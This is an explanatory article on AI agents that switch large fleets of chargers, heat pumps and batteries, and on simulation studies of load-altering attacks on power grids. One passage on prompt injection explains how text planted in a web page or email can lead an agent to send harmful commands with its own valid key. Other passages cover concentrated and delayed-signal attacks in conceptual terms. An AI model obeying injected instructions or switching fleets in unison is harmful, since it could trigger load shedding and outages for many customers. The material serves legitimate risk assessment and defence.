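# AI agents that control physical devices at scale, and load-altering attacks on power grids

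## How a power grid stays in balance and what an AI agent can switch

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model or another kind of learned model to choose actions, and carries them out through software tools. Some of those tools switch physical equipment. An agent may set a water heater, delay a car charger or discharge a home battery, and similar software may adjust pumps and furnaces in a factory. One heater has little effect on the electricity grid, but the fleet of devices that a single agent, company or platform can command may number many thousands. If a large part of a fleet changes its consumption within the same few seconds, the grid has to absorb the change much as it absorbs the failure of a power station. An attacker could cause such a change deliberately, but it could also result from a software error or from many agents reacting to the same price.

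Anyone deciding how much authority to give an AI agent that controls physical devices needs a basic understanding of the power grid and of the series of programs that connects the agent to a switch.

### Frequency, inertia and reserve

Power lines store almost no electricity, so generators, batteries and imports must always supply what customers draw plus what the network loses as heat. When supply falls short, the missing energy comes first from the heavy rotors in conventional power stations, which spin in step with the alternating voltage and slow down as they give up energy. The grid frequency, the rate at which the alternating current cycles, then falls from its nominal 50 hertz (60 in North America). Surplus supply raises it. Frequency therefore tracks the balance between supply and demand across the whole grid.

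The energy in those rotating masses is the grid's inertia. Some of the fullest public accounts of it come from Britain, where the National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances the grid and the regulator Ofgem oversees it. Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, an independent study for Ofgem, calls inertia very useful but not utterly essential, because any store of energy can do the same job if it is big enough and can charge or discharge quickly enough. This matters because solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through power electronics and add little or no mass that turns in step with the grid. NESO calculates total inertia by adding the inertia of each running generator, that of specially contracted machines, and an allowance for customers' own equipment (*Frequency Risk and Control Report Data Handbook*, 2025). The allowance is a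 single factor estimated from past events, and Bell doubts that one figure can fit every hour of the year, since the mix of equipment keeps changing.

Inertia slows a change in frequency but doesn't correct the imbalance that causes it. That takes reserve, which is generation, storage or demand kept ready to adjust. Bell describes reserve as headroom to produce more or consume less when frequency falls, and "footroom" to do the opposite when it rises. Because demand can provide both, a fleet of heaters and batteries can steady the grid as well as disturb it, and companies earn money by offering this service. According to NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025), the operator was buying around 2,000 megawatts of fast automatic response for each four-hour block of the day in early 2025. Part of that response continuously adjusts frequency within the range of 49.8 to 50.2 hertz, and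 the rest is used only after a failure.

Imbalances become emergencies when they develop quickly, but most are slow. NESO's *May 2026 Monthly Reported Metrics Incentives Report* (2026) records that on the afternoon of 2 May 2026, British demand rose while net imports fell, and frequency slid to 49.59 hertz. It stayed below 49.7 hertz for more than two minutes before automatic and operator action brought it back up. The day-ahead demand forecast for that day was wrong by as much as 5.2 gigawatts in one half-hour, nearly three times the largest single loss that NESO is preparing for (1.8 gigawatts). Such an error does little harm because it emerges over hours, so the control room can schedule power plants around it.

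### What happens after a sudden loss

How fast frequency begins to fall depends on the size of the imbalance and on the inertia that remains. The textbook relation is:

initial rate of change of frequency = (nominal frequency × imbalance) ÷ (2 × stored energy)

The imbalance is in megawatts and the stored energy in megawatt-seconds. The 2 appears because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so a one per cent drop in speed releases about two per cent of the energy. The relation holds only for the first moment, before anything else has responded. It depends on the size of the imbalance but not its cause, so switching off a thousand megawatts of generation gives the same result as switching on a thousand megawatts of load, except that losing a generator also removes its inertia.

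On 14 March 2025, a series of trips removed about 1,876 megawatts of supply from the British grid within 15 seconds, according to Zhou's NESO slides, *GB Grid-Forming Deployments Experience*. NESO's case study of the event puts inertia at 276.4 gigavolt-ampere-seconds, equivalent here to 276,400 megawatt-seconds. If all that supply had been lost at once, frequency would have started to fall at 50 × 1,876 ÷ (2 × 276,400), or about 0.17 hertz per second. The true initial rate was lower because the trips came one after another. The total loss was also larger than an ordinary single trip would cause, so the figure is best read as an upper bound for a bad day.

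At that rate, frequency would have fallen from its starting point of 50.12 hertz to 48.8, where Britain starts to disconnect customers, in about eight seconds. It actually stayed above 49.5 hertz. NESO had 1,683 megawatts of fast response under contract, nearly as much as the whole loss, and conditions at the start happened to help a little. When NESO simulated the event with much lower inertia and a starting frequency of 49.85 hertz, frequency still held above 49.2 but struggled to return to 49.5 within a minute, and the control room would have needed further reserve.

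Several layers of protection act after a loss like this. Inertia acts first and needs no signal or decision. Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Cybersecurity Threats to Power Grid Operations from the Demand-Side Response Ecosystem* that only inertia is fast enough to soften a load change that takes less than a second.

Automatic reserve responds next, over seconds to tens of seconds. Batteries and generators measure frequency locally and adjust their output without waiting for the control room. One British service starts only when frequency drops to 49.7 hertz, delivers its full agreed response within 30 seconds and holds it for half an hour. Many grids add a slower automatic loop called load frequency control. *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks* (Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues, 2025) describes how this loop shifts generators'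 set points to restore the nominal frequency.

Over the following minutes, people take over, and the grid operator instructs other power plants to start up or raise their output. This frees the fast reserve for the next failure. The energy company EDF gives the example of losing 1,400 megawatts of imports from Denmark. Half the flow disappeared at once and the rest a second later, but replacing it takes two hours.

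The last layer is under-frequency load shedding, the automatic disconnection of some customers when frequency falls too far, to save the rest of the grid. Britain's scheme has eight stages, between 48.8 and 47.8 hertz. Load shedding is meant as a last resort, but the relays respond to frequency alone, and in a fast enough fall they would operate before anyone in the control room had made sense of the alarms. Britain reached the first stage on 9 August 2019. Queensland's relays operated on 25 May 2021, when the state lost 3,045 megawatts of scheduled generation, according to the Australian market operator AEMO's incident report, *Trip of multiple generators and lines in Central Queensland* (2021). Bell asks whether load shedding still works as designed on a grid full of small generators, since a relay that disconnects a district's customers also disconnects its solar panels.

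Operators size these layers to a written standard. *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver, 2021) describes the British standard, which required frequency to stay at or above 49.5 hertz after a loss of up to 1,000 megawatts, and to return to that level within 60 seconds after a larger loss. Operators must also judge how much protection beyond the standard is worth its cost. NESO has proposed letting minimum inertia fall from 120 to 102 gigavolt-ampere-seconds while buying more fast response. It estimates that frequency would then reach 48.8 hertz about once in 30 years. Ofgem did not approve the proposal as first submitted and asked for more evidence, which NESO supplied in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026). The estimate is based largely on records of plant outages and transmission faults, which contain very little information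 about a large fleet of household devices switching by mistake.

### Lines, transformers and voltage

The arithmetic so far treats the whole grid as one spinning mass. NESO's model does the same, and its simulation of the March 2025 event closely matches the recorded frequency. Bell finds a worse fit for 9 August 2019, when the simulated frequency fell much lower than the real one. NESO fairly replies that nobody can reconstruct every detail of an event. A single-mass model is still a reasonable first approximation, but it leaves out the slight differences in frequency between locations after a disturbance. Because of these differences, relays in one region may operate while those in the next do not.

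Other limits are local. Every line, cable and transformer can carry only so much current before it overheats, and protection equipment disconnects it if the current goes too high. Voltage also has to stay within a set range at each point of the network. AEMO's *2025 Transition Plan for System Security* (2025) lists voltage control as a requirement separate from frequency and inertia, and NESO reports voltage and frequency excursions separately. NESO counts a frequency excursion when frequency is more than 0.5 hertz from nominal for over 60 seconds. On most of the high-voltage network, it counts a voltage excursion when voltage deviates by more than 10 per cent for over 15 minutes.

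Local limits often give operators more time to respond. Bell gives the example of an overhead line carrying more current than it can sustain indefinitely, but still within its 20-minute rating. If the operator reduces the flow before the 20 minutes are up, there should be no problem.

Forty home car chargers on one street, at seven kilowatts each, draw 280 kilowatts. That is about 0.002% of Britain's lowest national demand on record, 12.6 gigawatts on 24 May 2026, and too little for a frequency meter to register. It might well overload the transformer at the end of the street, though, if its designers assumed that neighbours would never all charge at once. A fleet can also cause trouble without changing the national balance, by raising consumption in one district while lowering it in another. A limit on a fleet's total power therefore protects the grid's frequency but does not by itself prevent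 local overloads.

A local voltage disturbance can lead to a national shortage of power. The British disconnections of August 2019 started when a short circuit on a single overhead line briefly pulled down the voltage. Some large generating units failed to ride through the dip, and small generators on local networks also tripped, leaving the country short of power.

### From a model's output to a switched device

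A language model only produces text, so it needs other software and hardware to switch a device. Suppose a householder asks an assistant to have the car ready by seven in the morning on the cheapest power available. The model processes the request, perhaps along with a tariff and a calendar, and writes a structured instruction that names a tool and its settings, such as a one o'clock start and an 80 per cent charge limit. Ordinary software around the model runs the tool, which sends the command over the internet to the charger manufacturer's servers, usually called the vendor cloud. The tool attaches a credential, a digital key showing that the sender may give orders for that account. The cloud checks the key and forwards the command to the charger, either directly or through a small hub in the home. The charger's electronics then close a switch, and current flows.

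In a factory, an industrial controller typically takes the place of the hub. It may enforce its own limits on temperature or pressure, regardless of the commands it receives. A home water heater usually has a thermostat and a safety cut-out, which protect the tank and the people near it but don't limit how many other heaters switch on in the same second.

The credential, more than any other link, determines how many devices a mistake can affect. The householder's key controls one charger, while a key belonging to the manufacturer's operations team may control every charger the company has sold. The vendor cloud can confirm that either key is valid, which establishes who sent a command but not whether the command makes sense.

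This chain also includes load controllers, organisations that remotely change the consumption or output of many customers' devices, often to move charging and heating away from the evening peak. Papers tend to call them aggregators. In the arrangement that Lakshminarayana and colleagues describe, the grid operator asks a load controller for more or less demand. The load controller passes the request to a customer energy manager, the software that manages one customer's appliances, which then adjusts each appliance. The manufacturer keeps a separate connection for monitoring and software updates. Two companies that may have no contact with each other can therefore control the same heat pump, and a complete list of who can switch it has to include both.

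The UK government's factsheet *Large load controllers* describes planned security duties for companies that control 300 megawatts or more. It also covers intermediaries with the ability and the authority to modify or process a load controller's signals on the way to the devices.

An AI agent can enter at almost any of these points. It may be a home assistant using one family's credentials, a program at the load controller that decides which ten thousand batteries discharge on a given night, or a service that an intermediary runs to translate one company's commands into another's format. The same model could do all three jobs, controlling anywhere from a few kilowatts to hundreds of megawatts depending on its credentials.

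### Load-altering attacks and prompt injection

A load-altering attack is a coordinated change in the consumption of many devices, meant to disturb the grid. In a static attack, the devices make one change that is fixed in advance. In a dynamic attack, they keep changing their consumption in response to the grid's measured frequency. The literature is mostly about high-wattage devices, which are connected appliances that draw about a kilowatt or more, such as water heaters, heat pumps and car chargers. Lakshminarayana and colleagues knew of no cyberattack that had shifted demand on a large scale, and what researchers know about the effects comes from simulation.

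The same paper describes two other ways demand could suddenly surge or drop. Customers may act together after an outside prompt, or appliances may respond together because of a wrong setting, a coding error or a shared signal. The effect on the rotors is the same, but the cause matters a good deal to whoever sets an agent's permissions, because stronger passwords keep out intruders but don't stop an authorised agent from acting on a bad instruction.

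An agent can pick up a bad instruction through prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need the agent's key, because the agent itself uses that key to send the command. The key is valid, so the vendor cloud accepts the command and the device switches, with no fault anywhere after the agent.

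## What simulation studies of load-altering attacks have found

Researchers study load-altering attacks in computer models because they can't test them on a working national grid. Their results vary widely. In one simulation, a 1% rise in demand leaves most of Poland without power, while in another, a 30% rise on a much larger grid causes no general blackout. Most of the difference comes from what each team included in its model and what it assumed the attacker could do. Some of those assumptions fit an AI agent's mistakes much better than others.

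### From the first definition to simulated blackouts

The idea of a load-altering attack dates from 2011, when *Distributed Internet-based Load Altering Attacks against Smart Power Grids*, by Mohsenian-Rad and Leon-Garcia, defined it as an attempt to damage the grid by changing loads that are reachable online. The change could overload circuits or upset the balance of supply and demand. The paper considered three kinds of load. The first is data centres, which can nearly double their consumption when their servers go from idle to busy. The second is some customers' water heaters, air conditioners and pool pumps, which utilities switch directly. The third is homes that automatically adjust their consumption to a price sent over the internet, so a false price could change consumption in many homes at once.

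Their example of direct switching was Florida Power & Light, which had legitimate control of 1,000 megawatts of household load through 800,000 remote switches. It had this control long before anyone proposed using a language model to switch household load.

The 2011 paper is mostly about defence. Protecting every vulnerable load would cost too much, so the authors looked for the cheapest set of loads to protect that would leave the rest unable to overload the network. They tested the method on a standard test grid of 24 nodes. A node is a point where lines, generators or customers connect, and in a small model one node may stand for a whole city. The paper covers the consequences of an attack far less than the cost of protection, which is its main weakness for anyone who wants to know how bad an attack would be.

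In *Dynamic Load Altering Attacks Against Power System Stability*, Amini, Pasqualetti and Mohsenian-Rad later added dynamic attacks. *Analysis of IoT-Based Load Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) classes these as the more severe kind, but the debate over blackouts has mainly concerned the simpler static attack.

That argument began with Soltan, Mittal and Poor's *BlackIoT* (2018). They assumed an attacker who has already taken over many high-wattage devices in one grid's area and can switch them in unison, but has no inside knowledge of the grid. They could not find a public model that was both large and detailed enough to show changes in frequency, so they used two models, each for a different question.

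The frequency simulations used a 9-node simplification of the western North American grid, with 315 megawatts of demand. A sudden rise in demand of about 30% caused all of the model's generators to disconnect. By the paper's estimate, that rise equals the load of roughly 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 water heaters. These figures apply only to the small model, and the real western grid is hundreds of times larger.

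To study line overloads, the researchers used data on the Polish transmission grid at two summer peaks. With the 2008 data, a 1% rise in demand (about 210 megawatts) set off a cascade in which 263 lines failed and 86% of demand lost supply. With the 2004 data, a 1% rise caused one line to fail and nobody lost power. Even a 10% rise left more than half of the 2004 demand connected. The researchers suggest that the lines in the 2008 case were already closer to their limits. They also produced an 85% outage in the 2008 case by raising demand in some places and lowering it in others, with almost no change in the total.

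Soltan and colleagues acknowledged that public data may not match real grids, and that some appliances take too long to reach full power to cause a sudden jump in demand. More importantly, they had not fully modelled the controls that stop a first failure from spreading, such as load shedding, so they described their cascades as a possible worst case. *Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices*, also from 2018, covered how to defend lines against such overloads.

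### Putting the protection equipment back in

A year later, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) added the missing controls in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*. Their simulator includes the relays that disconnect generators, the relays that shed load, and the equipment that responds to excess current or abnormal voltage. It also tracks the delay before each device acts.

They first went back to the 9-node grid and raised demand by 15% in two runs that differed only in whether relays could shed load. Without load shedding, every generator disconnected and the simulated grid blacked out. With it, the relays cut 15% of demand in two stages, the generators stayed on, and the load on the one overloaded line returned to a safe level.

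The main experiment used a model of a real regional grid in North America with more than 5,000 nodes and about 82 gigawatts of demand. The operator required the team to keep its name confidential. The simulated attacker controlled a given share of demand, spread evenly over the network, and switched all of it at once.

A 1% rise in demand lowered frequency from 60 hertz to about 59.88 and triggered no protection. A 10% rise, equivalent to more than eight million air conditioners by the study's estimate, triggered one stage of load shedding, which cut 5% of demand and stopped the fall in frequency. With a 30% rise, three stages of load shedding disconnected a quarter of demand, and parts of the grid began to run at different frequencies, as if they were separate grids. A 30% drop in demand caused about a quarter of generation to disconnect, after which frequency settled close to 60 hertz.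 None of these cases ended in a blackout of the whole grid.

This result is less comforting than the paper's title. In the 10% case, the relays save the grid by disconnecting customers who draw about four gigawatts. Huang and colleagues say that those customers would suffer, and that a grid split into islands is more vulnerable to further disturbances. They rule out, or nearly rule out, a collapse after which operators would need days to restart the system.

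They also disputed the Polish result. Grid operators have to plan for the loss of any single large component, a rule known as N-1. Texas, for example, holds at least 2,700 megawatts of reserve against the simultaneous loss of nuclear units, while 1% of its peak demand is about 700 megawatts. A grid that collapses after a disturbance of 1% of demand can't be meeting the rule, so either the Polish data describe an insecure grid or the simulation overstates the damage. They suspect the simulation because it removed a line from service as soon as its flow exceeded its rating. Real lines can carry an overload for some time, as in Bell's example of the 20-minute rating.

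Soltan and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argued that extra demand changes the flows on individual lines differently from the loss of a power station, so a grid that survives losing a station may not survive the extra demand. Huang and colleagues accept that the flows would differ but think it unlikely that such a small, widely spread rise would push lines over their limits. Their argument seems stronger, because demand forecasts are often wrong by more than 1%. Control rooms have hours to correct those errors, but a grid that failed at 1% would leave them very little room to do so.

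The 2019 study also has weaknesses. Its model is confidential, so outsiders can't check it. It assumes that the operator complies with N-1 and that every relay works as set, though it concedes that some past blackouts began when a protective device failed to act. Bell's doubt about load shedding on grids with many small generators applies here too. The study also assumes that the attack is spread evenly, which the next study challenged.

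### An attacker who knows the grid

*MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022) simulated attacks spread evenly over a 39-node model of the New England grid. Existing protection saved the grid in all but a few per cent of cases, which is consistent with the 2019 result for such attacks. Cardenas was an author of both papers.

They then gave the attacker a map of the network and current information on its condition, and concentrated the attack where the grid had the least margin. With 150,000 devices drawing three kilowatts each, such attacks often caused voltage collapse across the whole modelled grid, even with protection running. Conventional load shedding cuts demand roughly evenly across the grid, so it does little to relieve a severe shortage in one area. When they changed the relays to cut demand near the disturbance first, far fewer attacks succeeded.

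The best attack method in the paper scores 93% on the 9-node grid. This score measures how well the method predicts whether an attack would work, not the chance of a blackout at any given moment.

Both test grids are small, and each node in the New England model stands for a wide area. The attacker also needs enough devices in the right places and accurate data. An error of 5% in the figures for generation and consumption reduced the best method's performance by about 26%. On the other side of the ledger, Shekari and colleagues modelled more kinds of protection than the earlier teams, so nobody can dismiss their blackouts, as one might those of 2018, on the ground that the relays were missing. (Their table comparing the three papers credits the 2018 study with under-frequency load shedding, which Huang and colleagues list as absent from it.)

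The two later papers are compatible, because a grid that withstands a large change in load spread across its whole area may still fail under a smaller one concentrated in a vulnerable part. Researchers have not settled how often full-sized grids have such weak spots, and they can't determine this from a 39-node model.

### National case studies: Great Britain and Sweden

More recent studies estimate how large a change in demand particular countries' grids could absorb. Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025), in *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, used NESO's published 36-zone model of the British transmission grid, with about 40 gigawatts of demand. They simulated an attacker switching on a block of load in one step, then repeated the simulation with larger blocks until frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, the level at which Britain starts to disconnect customers.

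Without batteries, that took 1,027 megawatts. With 500 megawatts of batteries providing fast response, it took 1,541 megawatts, an increase of 514. A 400-megawatt fleet raised the threshold by 404 megawatts, and a 600-megawatt fleet raised it by 605. In this model, each megawatt of fast battery response therefore raised the threshold by about one megawatt.

The real British grid withstood a loss much larger than 1,027 megawatts in March 2025, so that figure should not be taken as its breaking point. It helped that the loss came in several steps, but the larger difference from the simulations was reserve. NESO had more than three times as much fast response under contract that day as the main simulations include, and the run that produced the lowest threshold had none.

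The model is also limited because it derives from a 2013 planning document and gives every conventional generator the same fixed inertia constant. Its rates of change of frequency look mislabelled, since those in the runs without batteries are about fifty or more times the British limit quoted in the paper, and the authors don't comment on this. The megawatt thresholds are more useful than these rates.

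Maksud and Lakshminarayana wrote with regulation in mind, because the British government has to decide which load controllers are large enough to need security duties. The government plans to set the threshold at 300 megawatts. In their model, the smallest load change that pushed the grid's frequency out of its normal range was 660 megawatts, more than twice that. This leaves some margin, but two or three companies making the same mistake could use it up.

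The study also tested adding the load in three steps. Frequency then stayed within the normal range for the smaller of two test increases, but the larger one still brought it down to 48.8 hertz, though later. Spreading out the increase gives reserve time to act, but it can't make up for too little reserve. The study calls the stepped version a dynamic attack, but unlike the dynamic attacks in the earlier literature, it does not respond to frequency, and it is milder than the single step.

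*The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Myrén, Afzal and Asplund, 2025) examines whether the batteries, heat pumps and chargers that load controllers manage in Sweden together already pose a national risk. It cites an estimate of 1,747 megawatts of this flexible capacity in 2025, growing to 8,000 by 2030. In the paper's scenario, an attacker controls a large part of this capacity through the companies that coordinate it.

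The researchers used the same 9-node grid model as the 2018 study, scaled to Swedish conditions, and checked it against real failures, which is unusual in this literature. In 2011, Sweden lost a 1,400-megawatt nuclear reactor, and frequency dropped to 49.36 hertz. In February 2023, a fault on a cable link caused a 1,675-megawatt imbalance, and frequency dropped to 49.41 hertz. In April 2023, several generators disconnected, removing 2,130 megawatts, and frequency dropped to 49.3 hertz. When the researchers put equivalent jumps in demand into the model, its frequency fell to similar low points. The largest jump lowered it to 49.17 hertz, which is below the real figure, but the real grid had started from 50.1, so the two falls were about the same size. The model recovered in roughly 12 seconds, while the real grid took about 30.

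Myrén and colleagues conclude that current flexible capacity might be enough to disrupt the grid nationally, where "disrupt" means pushing frequency below 49.5 hertz. Their comparison with three real failures supports a weaker conclusion, because the grid survived all three without needing its last line of defence, automatic disconnection at 48.8 hertz. An attacker would also need most of the country's flexible capacity to match even the smallest failure. The authors say that changes on the scale of all three were feasible in 2025, but the largest was 2,130 megawatts, which exceeds the 1,747 megawatts of flexible capacity they say existed.

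In one test, the researchers subtracted the available reserve from a 1,000-megawatt drop in battery consumption and found that frequency stayed within its normal range. This test made the generous assumption that the reserve responds instantly. They also found that repeated switching kept frequency swinging but did not make the swings grow. They left line limits, relays and a fuller treatment of reserve for future work. The paper's projection for 2030 is more worrying, because a controller or attacker would then need a much smaller share of the total to cause an imbalance as large as those Sweden has already seen.

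### Delayed signals in Germany and solar inverters in Hawaii

Two studies from 2026 examine the equipment instead of the grid. In Germany, network operators and energy traders are to send many of their control signals through certified gateways linked to smart meters. Stoll, Pottkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure*, showed in theory and in a laboratory that an attacker on the network path could hold back a genuine signal for hours and then let it through, even without being able to read or alter it. In the configurations they examined, encryption proves that a command is authentic but not that it is recent. An instruction that would have helped the grid in the morning may harm it in the afternoon, and releasing many held signals together would produce a sudden change in load.

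The authors estimated the possible effect by counting devices and did not simulate the grid. From a 2017 study by Dabrowski and colleagues, they took the ratio between the reserve and the imbalance that would lower the Central European grid's frequency by one hertz, the point at which load shedding starts there. Applying this ratio to the reserve held in 2026 puts that imbalance at about 6.9 to 12.1 gigawatts. They estimate that in an extreme case some 1.18 million German home chargers might be running at once, and their combined load would exceed the lower figure but not the upper one.

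A lot has to go wrong for that number to matter. The attacker would need about a million relevant signals waiting at the same time, and Stoll and colleagues don't know whether what an attacker learns about one connection carries over to others. Many German generators also ignore remote commands when frequency is far from normal. The thresholds are old, and Stoll and colleagues call them indicative. Huang and colleagues had already criticised the 2017 study for treating all the generators in Europe as a single machine. The laboratory result is therefore much firmer than the estimate of an attack's effect on the grid. The laboratory result also matters more for AI agents, because an agent's command can arrive late with no attacker involved.

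The Hawaii study, *Grid Trouble in Paradise* (Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues, 2026), is about generation. The team searched internet scanning data for solar inverters, the electronics that connect panels to the grid, and for the systems that monitor them. They identified 66,379 of these that anyone could reach from the public internet, in more than 150 countries, and linked at least 11,826 to known vulnerabilities. They therefore counted devices that an attacker might reach, whereas earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls some number of devices.

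On Oahu, the exposed and vulnerable equipment totalled 571 devices with 41.1 megawatts of generating capacity. Researchers placed it in a synthetic 37-node model of the island's grid and used an optimisation program to search for the most harmful settings. In the worst case, voltage fell more than 10% below normal at 18 nodes, and 6 of the 89 lines were overloaded. Either condition can damage equipment or cause protective devices to disconnect it.

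Raymaker and colleagues rightly present this as an upper bound, because a real intruder would be unlikely to find the worst combination exactly. They also argue that attacks through inverters need far fewer devices than attacks through household appliances. An inverter can change both ordinary power and reactive power, which supports voltage without delivering energy. This technical difference is real, but the comparison of device numbers is uneven because it compares voltage and line problems on one island with frequency collapse or cascading blackouts on much larger grids.

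### Which assumptions drive the differences

The studies of demand changes are easier to compare when their main assumptions stand next to their results.

| Study | Grid model | Change in demand | Under-frequency load shedding modelled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues | 9 nodes | About 30% rise | No | All generators disconnect |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, 2008 data | 1% rise | No | 86% of demand loses supply |
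| Huang and colleagues | Real grid, over 5,000 nodes | 30% rise, evenly spread | Yes | A quarter of demand cut, no general blackout |
| Shekari and colleagues | 39 nodes | 150,000 devices, concentrated | Yes | Often a blackout |
| Maksud and Lakshminarayana | Great Britain, 36 zones | 1,027 megawatts, no batteries | Yes | First stage of load shedding |
| Myrén and colleagues | 9 nodes, scaled to Sweden | 12% rise | No | Fall to 49.17 hertz, then recovery |

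Most of the difference between the 2018 and 2019 results comes from how the simulations modelled grid protection, and the paired runs on the 9-node grid are the clearest evidence in the dispute. Load shedding helps only when demand exceeds supply. If a large fleet of devices suddenly stops consuming, the grid has a surplus, and disconnecting customers would make it worse. In the simulation by Huang and colleagues, the grid survived a 30% drop in demand by disconnecting generators. The Swedish team found that its model was slightly more sensitive to drops in demand than to rises, and Sweden has smaller reserves for dealing with a surplus than for dealing with a shortage. The risk that an agent pauses all the chargers it controls therefore deserves as much attention as the risk that it starts them all.

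Inertia and reserve determine how much time and margin the grid has before protection acts. Soltan and colleagues ran their frequency tests at two levels of inertia, and some load changes that were harmless at the higher level pushed frequency past its limits at the lower one. Since real inertia varies from hour to hour, any single threshold in megawatts applies only to the conditions it was calculated for. The British results show that reserve matters just as much. A grid with little inertia but plenty of fast batteries may do better than an older grid with more inertia and few fast batteries, so warnings based only on falling inertia are incomplete.

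The share of demand under control varies from 1% to 30% across these papers, but percentages are hard to compare between grids. Operators size reserve mainly to cover the largest loss they plan for, and that loss doesn't grow in proportion to the grid. In Texas, 1% of peak demand is about a quarter of the reserve held for the loss of nuclear units. In the much larger eastern and western grids of North America, Huang and colleagues put 1% at slightly more than the loss of two nuclear units. A company can better judge whether its own fleet is large enough to worry about by comparing the fleet's load in megawatts with the largest loss that the local operator plans for.

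The 2019 and 2022 studies differ in how much the attacker knows about the grid. This matters for AI agents because a mistake, such as a faulty update or a misread price, is not aimed at the weak parts of a network. The simulations that spread load changes evenly are therefore the closer guide to accidents, and their results are fairly reassuring about total collapse. They are an imperfect guide because a company's customers may be clustered in a few towns, and an error in one regional setting would fall entirely on one area. They are also less applicable to an agent misled by an intruder, who may know a good deal about the grid even if the agent knows nothing.

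Every one of the grid simulations also starts with the devices already under control and, in most cases, switching at the same instant. An intruder would have to work to achieve this, and in the studies it is a generous assumption about attackers. But a load controller's ordinary software is built to send one command to a whole fleet, so an AI agent with fleet-wide credentials would have this control as part of its job.

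### Attacks and failures on real grids

In the real attacks that these papers describe, intruders used the utilities' own systems to switch the network, not the appliances connected to it. In December 2015, intruders entered the control systems of three electricity distributors in Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers, as Huang and colleagues recount. A second attack a year later left part of Kyiv without power for more than an hour.

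The closest case so far came in December 2025. According to Raymaker and colleagues, a coordinated attack on Poland's renewable energy sector used internet-exposed control interfaces to disrupt equipment across the country. A later analysis estimated that a broader version could have removed more than a gigawatt of generation at once. As in the simulations of load-altering attacks, the attackers worked through many scattered installations instead of one control centre, but they targeted generation rather than consumption.

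On the published evidence, load-altering attacks on power grids have happened only in simulation. Lakshminarayana and colleagues, writing in 2023, knew of no cyberattack that had shifted demand on a large scale, and the British and Swedish studies of 2025 don't cite one either. An attempt may have gone unreported, or an operator may have mistaken it for ordinary variation in demand, since operators see total demand and not individual appliances.

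Accidental failures are therefore the best available check on the models, and their outcomes are mixed. The British grid in March 2025 and the Swedish grid in all three of its cases absorbed sudden losses of between 1.4 and 2.1 gigawatts without load shedding, but the British grid had to disconnect customers in August 2019. All of these were shortages of power. Myrén and colleagues found no Swedish incident in which a large amount of demand had suddenly disappeared, so they could not compare their simulations of a mass switch-off with a real event.

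## Measuring how much power an agent can switch

The simulations start with someone already controlling a set number of megawatts. Working out that number for a real AI agent is the first step in deciding how much authority the agent should have. A company that doesn't know whether its agent can switch 5 megawatts or 500 has no basis for choosing a cap.

The combined power rating of all the devices on an agent's account is a reasonable first estimate of how much power the agent can switch. It leaves out power the agent can switch without commanding any device directly, and it overstates how much the agent could switch on a particular evening.

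### Direct and indirect authority

For each of the agent's credentials, the inventory lists every device that would accept a command, its manufacturer's rating, whether it can supply power as well as draw it, and where it connects. Location matters because lines and transformers have local limits, and because the grids in Britain and Germany have separate frequencies, so devices in the two countries don't add up to one disturbance. The inventory should cover everything the credentials permit, including actions the agent has never taken.

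Following the control chain shows where an agent has indirect authority. The British energy ministry describes this chain in its draft *Scoping Guidance for the Load Control sub-sector* (DESNZ, 2026), which it wrote for security assessments. The chain runs from the first market or grid signal, through dispatch, transmission and a local controller, to the physical change in a battery or charger. The ministry warns that companies often look only at the central platform, and it expects a written reason for every system they leave out.

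An agent that sets tomorrow's charging times today has in effect already switched those cars, and the schedule may still run after someone withdraws the agent's key. The inventory therefore has to include commands waiting in devices and vendor clouds. Changes to settings are easier to overlook than schedules. If an agent lowers the default room temperature by two degrees, many heat pumps will stop, but the logs will contain no "off" command.

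An agent that publishes electricity prices can indirectly control homes that respond to those prices, as Mohsenian-Rad and Leon-Garcia described. The UK's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero also includes price and weather data in the control chain. Unless the company running the agent has measured how its customers' devices respond, it should count their full rated power as power the agent can switch.

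Software updates usually reach the most devices. A manufacturer may be able to update every device it has sold, including those whose owners never joined a flexibility scheme, and an update can change the limits that the rest of the inventory depends on. If an agent can release updates without a person's approval, its inventory should include every device those updates reach. If an agent instructs other agents, its inventory should also include their devices. Each device should count only once, since the same heat pump may be on several lists.

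Losing control of devices can also change load. The UK government's factsheet on large load controllers describes a hypothetical company that manages about 500 megawatts, where malware disables the control systems and demand suddenly drops. The example doesn't depend on anyone sending a harmful command, so the inventory should also record what each device does when commands stop arriving.

### Installed power and the largest swing

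Suppose a load controller manages 120,000 devices in three groups, all within one agent's reach.

| Devices | Number | Rating | Installed power | Largest swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car chargers | 40,000 | 7 kW | 280 MW | 280 MW |
| Heat pumps | 60,000 | 2 kW | 120 MW | 120 MW |
| Home batteries | 20,000 | 5 kW | 100 MW | 200 MW |
| Whole fleet | 120,000 | | 500 MW | 600 MW |

The two totals differ because of the batteries. A charger drawing 7 kilowatts can only stop, which cuts demand on the grid by 7 kilowatts. A battery charging at 5 kilowatts can switch to discharging at 5 kilowatts, which cuts net demand by 10. The fleet draws 500 megawatts when everything is running and the batteries are charging. It supplies 100 megawatts when the batteries are discharging and everything else is off, a change of 600 megawatts.

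Some car chargers can also feed power from the car back to the grid. If all 40,000 chargers in this fleet were upgraded to do so, the largest swing the agent could cause would rise by nearly half, to 880 megawatts. Installed power would stay at 500 megawatts, and the number of devices would not change.

A home battery should count at its full power even though it may run flat after a couple of hours, because a sudden imbalance between supply and demand does its damage much sooner.

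### What is available at a given hour

The fleet will almost never deliver the full 600 megawatts. A car charger can draw power only when the car is at home, plugged in and not fully charged. A heat pump rarely needs to run when the house is already warm, and some devices will be offline.

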